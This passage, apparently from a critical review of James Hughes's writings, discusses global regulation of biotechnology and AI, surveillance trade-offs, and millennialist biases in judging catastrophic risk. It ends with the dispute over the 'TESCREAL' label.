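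The error matters because Hughes argued that bans were politically impossible and that regulation was the realistic alternative. In this case, governments had accepted a ban on a class of weapons, and the United States then refused the inspections. A government risks little by accepting a ban without inspections, whereas inspectors may discover its secrets. Soviet cheating shows why verification is necessary, but Joy had asked for it too. The convention also shows that a ban can be narrow, since it forbids turning germs into weapons but leaves vaccine research legal.

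Hughes knew that states would resist. He cited the arms-control analyst Amy Smithson, who held that inspectors could check biotechnology sites without exposing secrets, and he called for a global movement strong enough to overcome companies and governments. To show that this was not utopian, he listed political upheavals that few had expected, including the collapse of the Soviet Union. But he insisted that the regime must exist before the threats emerge. He did not say whether, if it came late, research should wait, which would be a temporary relinquishment, or go ahead and accept the dangers without the controls.

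### Surveillance and freedom

Hughes accepted that safety and freedom would sometimes conflict, but he thought that free societies were also better at finding dangers. The worst threats, in his view, came from secret military programmes and from groups hidden in closed states. Trade unions, campaigners and independent advisers can raise the alarm only where the government lets them. (He would later warn explicitly against authoritarian short cuts.)

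Soviet history supports him. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. But the case shows the limits of Hughes's reply, because openness helps an agency least in the closed states that worry him most. Reviewing research before publication also reduces openness by hiding some risky work from the unions and campaigners who are supposed to notice it.

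Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought such surveillance dangerous in itself. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, criticised Bostrom's later proposals for preventive policing, but his objections apply to Hughes too. He argued that because much the same science serves good and bad purposes, the authorities would have to watch everyone in a field, and researchers who feared losing their trade secrets might abandon useful work, including work on defences. He also doubted that any global body could persuade every government to allow such monitoring, and warned that the monitoring system could be used for severe repression.

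Hughes's proposed controls vary in how intrusive they are. A DNA machine that blocks requests to print smallpox intrudes very little on an honest biologist. He also proposed scanning scientific publications to identify researchers whose work might be dangerous, which is much more intrusive.

### One regulator or many?

The law professor Craig Lerner (2018) objected to concentrating so much power in a global body. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, he argued that countries expecting large gains from a technology would never agree to restrict it, and that such a body would be slow, prone to groupthink and accountable to no clear group of voters. He also considered global tyranny itself a possible catastrophe.

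He also made a mathematical case for dividing the work. If ten teams tackle a problem separately and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

This is a good argument for letting many laboratories search for a vaccine, but the same calculation is a reason not to leave containment to each country. If ten countries each have a 10 per cent chance of letting a deadly virus escape, the chance of at least one escape is also 65 per cent, and one may be enough. A common safety standard that cut each country's risk to 1 per cent would reduce the combined risk to just under 10 per cent. Hughes could therefore accept Lerner's case for independent research and still want common rules for containment, though a mistake in those rules would expose every country at once.

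Lerner's own alternative for AI is weak. He recommended voluntary guidelines like those biologists adopted at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and suggested that computer scientists might accept them to avoid harsher regulation. But earlier in the same article he had argued that scientists could easily evade or ignore voluntary rules when the rewards for breaking them were large.

Thierer also favoured informal rules and constant contact between governments. He cited historical work claiming that regulation had slowed American progress in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. Hughes had expected a well-funded regulatory regime to stimulate innovation more than it slowed it, because most twentieth-century innovation came from large laboratories that were already regulated. That history shows that innovation can happen under regulation, but not that regulation helped it.

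### Could a global regulator ban enhancement?

Hughes had argued that national regulation would make bans on enhancement less likely. Bailey, his libertarian critic, thought that a stronger United Nations might make them more likely. He pointed out in Reason that the UN had just called on its members to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The wording was ambiguous, but he warned that the next vote might be less favourable to transhumanists.

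The General Assembly passed that declaration in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It was not binding, and Britain continued to license the cloning of embryos for research. The powers Hughes proposed might allow a similar majority to enforce its view. People could no longer escape a ban by travelling, as Italian fertility patients had done, because it would apply everywhere. A lasting ban of this kind might even cause what Bostrom called a "crunch", in which humanity survives but never realises its potential.

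Limiting the agency's powers would answer much of this objection. The agency could control pathogens, replicators and other means of mass destruction, and leave treatments that endanger only the patient to national regulators. Most of the measures in Hughes's chapter would fall within this limit. But he also wanted the regime to ensure that the new technologies spread safely and fairly, and *Citizen Cyborg* gave its global agencies authority over health risks in general. Under such a wide mandate, a hostile majority could present a ban on enhancement as a safety measure.

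### Monitoring and teaching artificial intelligence

Hughes wrote that the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" to AI research, so surveillance would have to extend across the world's information networks. He thought a mind might arise by accident because, in his view, the internet was already as complex as a human brain. If so, watching for dangerous AI would resemble watching for computer viruses. Lerner and Thierer also doubted that governments could control AI research, because people could do it cheaply and out of sight.

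Companies have instead built the most powerful AI systems deliberately, in data centres that need enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had trained its Grok 4 model on a cluster of 200,000 such chips in Memphis, Tennessee. A site like that is far easier to find than a small biological laboratory. Joy's demand for checks both online and at physical sites has held up better than Hughes's claim.

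Hughes was closer to the truth about what happens after training. Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it and run it on much less hardware than was needed to train it, so inspecting data centres could help control who creates the most powerful models but not everything people do with them. Easier inspection also doesn't make governments more willing to accept it. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, three scholars judged that world leaders had missed an opportunity for global AI governance. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

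Hughes also doubted that programmers could make AI safe by building in fixed moral rules, such as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which put human welfare and obedience to humans above a robot's own survival. Minds that learn can change, and general rules are hard to apply to particular dilemmas. He expected such rules to work about as well as moral education does for people.

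The comparison has held up fairly well. Developers now shape a model's conduct largely by training it on examples and written principles, and the results are uneven. They still have much more control than a teacher has over a pupil, because they can test a model in thousands of situations, retrain it and withdraw it from use. But a fault in one model may appear in millions of copies at once. If AI became as powerful as Hughes feared, the moral reliability of an ordinary person would not be enough. Much would then depend on the "secure constraints and failsafes" he hoped engineers could add, but he did not explain how these would work.

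Hughes does not seem to have returned to the subject in as much detail. The publication list in *James J. Hughes CV* runs to 2023 and includes a white paper he co-wrote that year on making virtual worlds safe for citizens, workers and consumers, but no 2023 title on regulating AI. Neither he nor his institute appears to have published a detailed plan for AI regulation since then.

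## How, according to Hughes, do hopes and fears about the end of the world distort judgements of risk?

Hughes's plan for global regulation required people to judge a kind of disaster that none of them had lived through, and he doubted that many could do this calmly. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argued that such dangers awaken millennialism, the expectation that the present world will end or change completely and that a perfect one will replace it. He made the same argument that year in an Oxford lecture, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*.

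Hughes did not think anyone could get rid of hopes and fears about the end of the world, and he saw some use in them, because they move people who would ignore probabilities. According to the chapter's abstract, he aimed to "tap millennialism's energy without being led astray by it".

### Three views of what people can do

Hughes borrowed three terms from Christian theology and sorted them by how much each view leaves to human beings.

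| View | What people can do | Religious example | Secular example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premillennialism: the world gets much worse until an outside force puts it right | Prepare themselves and others, but not change the timing or the result | Followers of William Miller, a nineteenth-century American who read the Book of Revelation as a timetable | Marxists who expect capitalism to destroy itself, so that revolutionaries need only explain this to the workers |
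| Amillennialism: the perfect age has already begun, in some institution | Support the institution and help it spread | The early Catholic Church, which taught that God's kingdom was growing gradually through the church | Communists abroad who took Stalin's Soviet Union for a paradise |
| Post-millennialism: the perfect age comes only after people have prepared the way | Build the better society themselves | Protestant reformers who campaigned against slavery and alcohol | Leninists, who thought workers needed a revolutionary party to lead them |

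Marxists appear in both the first and last rows because they expected the same future but disagreed about whether they needed to help bring it about, which can lead people to behave quite differently.

### The four errors

Hughes warned of four errors. Utopian optimists are too sure that things will turn out well, and apocalyptic pessimists are too sure that they will turn out badly. Fatalists think nothing people do will affect the outcome. Messianists think that one person, group or project has a unique role in bringing about the good future.

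A hypothetical case shows what each error does to a decision. Suppose that a public programme of vaccines and laboratory inspections would lower the chance of an engineered virus killing a million people from p to q. The number of lives it saves, in expectation, is

(p − q) × 1,000,000.

If p is 10 per cent and q is 6 per cent, the programme saves 40,000 lives. An optimist who puts p at 0.1 per cent can credit it with at most 1,000, since q can't fall below zero. A fatalist who assumes that q equals p sees no benefit, and neither does a pessimist who considers the virus unstoppable. A pessimist who believes that only a total research ban would stop it may accept a ban that gives up far too much. A messianic scientist, convinced that only his own laboratory can find the cure, sees no point in the public programme. Very different moods can therefore lead people to neglect the programme.

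### Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy

Hughes found both optimism and fatalism in Ray Kurzweil, who held that computing, genetics and other technologies improve exponentially. Kurzweil predicted that by 2045 this progress would bring the Singularity, when people would merge with machines much more intelligent than themselves. He acknowledged that such machines might destroy humanity, but Hughes thought this never dampened Kurzweil's enthusiasm. Kurzweil also insisted that progress had continued through wars, plagues and depressions, which suggests that governments could do little to alter it. Critics replied that he ignored technologies that had stalled.

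Some people call the Singularity the "techno-rapture", after the belief that God will lift the faithful out of the world before its worst days. In the technological version, people who adopt life extension early survive long enough to upload their minds into machines, and everyone else may be left behind. The technology writer Kevin Kelly noticed that most such predictions fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime, and suspected wishful thinking. Wishful thinking can easily skew exponential forecasts, because a small change in the assumed growth rate greatly changes the result. Computing power grows about a millionfold in 30 years if it doubles every 18 months, but only about 33,000-fold if it doubles every two years.

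The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity. He wrote that any entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", with its matter and energy put to other uses. He thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth. Hughes saw this as damnation for late adopters and paradise for an elect who left in time.

Bill Joy, the advocate of relinquishment, feared the future that Kurzweil welcomed, but Hughes pointed out that they agreed about which technologies were coming and when. He also said that both, as entrepreneurs, distrusted regulation. Their joint 2005 statement on the 1918 influenza genome fits that description, since it asked scientific organisations, not governments, to agree on limits to publication, but Joy's original essay had demanded inspections. Hughes added that within a year of the statement, American government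 scientists had used the genome to develop a vaccine against the strain.

### His test and his warning

Hughes recommended testing a view of the future by asking whether it neglects what politics, collective action and state policy could change. Kurzweil does badly on this test, but Joy does better than Hughes allowed, because the inspections Joy wanted would need governments. Hughes recognised exceptions, such as a gamma-ray burst from colliding stars, which no policy could stop. The test was part of what he called a "historically informed cognitive therapy", in which people look for evidence and rival analyses that their hopes or fears have led them to overlook.

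Hughes worried about what people do once they decide that politics is too slow. Some turn to an authoritarian leader or to violence because they want decisive action. They may also divide everyone into friends and enemies of the coming age, and if they believe the future of humanity is at stake, almost any treatment of an enemy can seem justified. Hughes's examples include Al Qaeda, the Oklahoma City bombing and Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He chose these cases because people had died in them, so they don't show how often millennial belief leads to violence.

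Hughes expected more attacks wherever believers gave particular scientists, politicians or firms a special role in their story about the end of the world, as the Unabomber had done with engineers. He therefore preferred to regulate whole fields of technology. But when only a few companies can build the most powerful AI systems, even rules for the whole field will mostly affect those companies.

### Fear that helped and fear that misled

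Hughes gave the Year 2000 computer bug as an example of useful fear. Older software stored years as two digits, so engineers worried that computers running power plants, air traffic control and sewers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Some Christians saw a sign of the end times, some survivalists bought guns and generators, and some opponents of technology urged people to leave the electricity grid. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and the date passed without major failures. Hughes thought apocalyptic anxiety had helped motivate the repairs.

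He acknowledged that people still disagreed about how much of the spending was necessary. Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and also had little trouble, although they may have benefited from software that others had fixed. Even if the repairs prevented disaster, the case was unusually easy. Engineers knew the fault, the remedy and the exact deadline, whereas nobody has such a date for an engineered plague. Managers also had ordinary reasons to act, such as the fear of lawsuits.

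Hughes used American spending on bioterrorism as his example of fear distorting judgement. The Clinton administration and Congress began large programmes in the 1990s, after details of the Soviet germ weapons effort emerged. The journalist Laurie Garrett warned that the money would do more good in global public health. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration put still more emphasis on bioterrorism, which Hughes considered both less likely and less lethal than a natural pandemic. He wrote that apocalyptic fears were "arguably" to blame, together with neo-conservatives and the biotechnology lobby.

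Later events mostly support his priorities. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, whereas countries have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19. But governments did not entirely neglect natural epidemics. In 2005 President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and a smallpox vaccine developed with biodefence money proved useful against mpox in 2022. Hughes's position is also hard to reconcile with his 2007 chapter, in which engineered pathogens were the best-documented of Joy's dangers. He could reply that terrorists in 2001 had much cruder weapons than they might have later. He also suggested that governments had perhaps felt too little apocalyptic anxiety about natural plagues, which implies that correcting misplaced fear may sometimes require fearing another danger more.

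### Does a resemblance to prophecy count against a forecast?

The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Hughes acknowledged this, writing that apocalyptic anxiety was "entirely warranted" in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. He also said that he was not assessing the evidence for exponential change or for any particular catastrophe. But judging whether hope or fear has distorted an estimate requires some idea of what a sound estimate would be, which depends on that evidence. If a forecast resembles the Rapture, that is a reason to recheck it, but the resemblance alone does not justify lowering it.

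The AI forecasts he discussed support this. He reported that Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who introduced the idea of a technological Singularity in 1993, expected self-willed artificial intelligence by 2023. That year passed without the break in history Vinge had in mind, though Vinge had given a range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. By late 2026, AI systems could solve mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades and do a day's programming with little help, although people still ran the governments and companies that used them. Miller's followers had no such partial success when his date for the Second Coming passed in 1844. Vinge's forecast, at least as Hughes reported it, was early but right about the direction, and a reader who had dismissed it as disguised religion would have been badly prepared. Kurzweil's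 date of 2045 has not yet arrived.

The comparison is still popular. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) treats the "techno-utopian dream" as a story that Moravec and Kurzweil told early on and others now repeat.

### Do messianic movements neglect collective action?

Hughes claimed that all four errors lead people to underrate collective action. He thought messianists wanted public approval for their mission but had no interest in winning support for a policy. His own historical account includes counterexamples. He wrote that millennial beliefs helped a Buddhist socialist movement take power in Burma in 1948. He also included the American civil rights movement among the movements whose leaders promised a new Zion, and its members marched, went to court and lobbied for particular laws.

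In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, the medieval historian Matthew Gabriele said that Catholic and Orthodox Christians might support a divinely anointed king or lead a moral reform in the hope of delaying the end, but he guessed that a belief in predestination was more likely to produce inaction. Fear of AI has also led to ordinary political demands. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Hughes could more easily have defended the claim that messianists are bad at compromising with people who don't share their faith.

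The psychologists Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues have since tested how such beliefs relate to support for action in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (2026). They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 American adults, having registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The participants were Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They said how near they thought the end was, whether humans or a divine force would cause it, how much control they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological risks, and asked how severe these were, how much risk was tolerable and whether extreme action was justified. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers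 No Longer Fringe* (2026), such action included spending 10 per cent of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

About a third of the participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who thought the end was near considered the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* adds that people who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept drastic intervention. StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16 per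 cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate.

These results support Hughes on fatalism but not on apocalyptic belief in general. They also partly support his worry about authoritarian shortcuts, although being willing to spend a tenth of national income is very different from being willing to impose martial law. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk and, to the researchers' surprise, also supported more extreme action. Billet suggested in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people can bear distressing threats more easily if they believe their actions matter and a utopia will follow. This sounds close to Hughes's messianic error. But the survey can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes, and it did not measure whether people judged risk accurately.

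### The dispute over "TESCREAL"

Hughes compared futurists with religious believers to help the futurists reason better. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher whose 2015 essay on existential risk had appeared on the IEET's website, later used a similar comparison to condemn them. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which envisions a future for minds in space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means a community devoted to better reasoning, effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter enormously.

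Gebru and Torres argue that these form one ideological bundle, and that it drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do almost any intellectual task. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their grounds for grouping the ideologies together. They descend from the eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and they share many members, discriminatory attitudes, money from technology billionaires and an expectation of either utopia or apocalypse. Hughes noticed in 2008 that Kurzweil and Joy shared most of their assumptions, but Gebru and Torres draw a much harsher conclusion. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, Gebru's institute, they believe that people building such systems use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for present harms.

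Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to critics of TESCREAL in the 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They shared some of the criticisms, particularly of the Silicon Valley elite, but thought the critics had treated a varied set of ideas as the work of a cabal and ignored the progressive wing of each philosophy. They also objected that wholesale condemnation discouraged people from thinking about humanity's future just when new technologies made this urgent. For AI risk, this means that someone who rejects the politics of those who warn of catastrophe still needs to find out whether they are right. Hughes and Sennesh returned to the dispute in July 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, where the topics included the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and whether AI had changed everything.

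The charge of conspiracy thinking goes too far. Bostrom openly co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and a leading institute for existential risk, and Hughes had complained about Peter Thiel's money in the transhumanist movement. Gebru and Torres also accept that not everyone trying to build general AI holds these beliefs. Yet movements with common origins can differ in their politics, as Hughes's long quarrel with the libertarians shows. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan criticises the label but thinks it identifies assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Brennan gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay causes deaths. Both expect AI to determine much of the future. But Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting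 transhumanism.

The argument from eugenics has the same limit as Hughes's argument from religion, because a warning can be true even if its ideas have discreditable origins. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay by a defender of effective altruism, uses the same method against the critics, tracing their talk of millenarianism to twentieth-century disputes about Christian post-millennialism. Knowing where ideas came from doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about that chance, since people who think AI might cause human extinction within 30 years worry more about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change.
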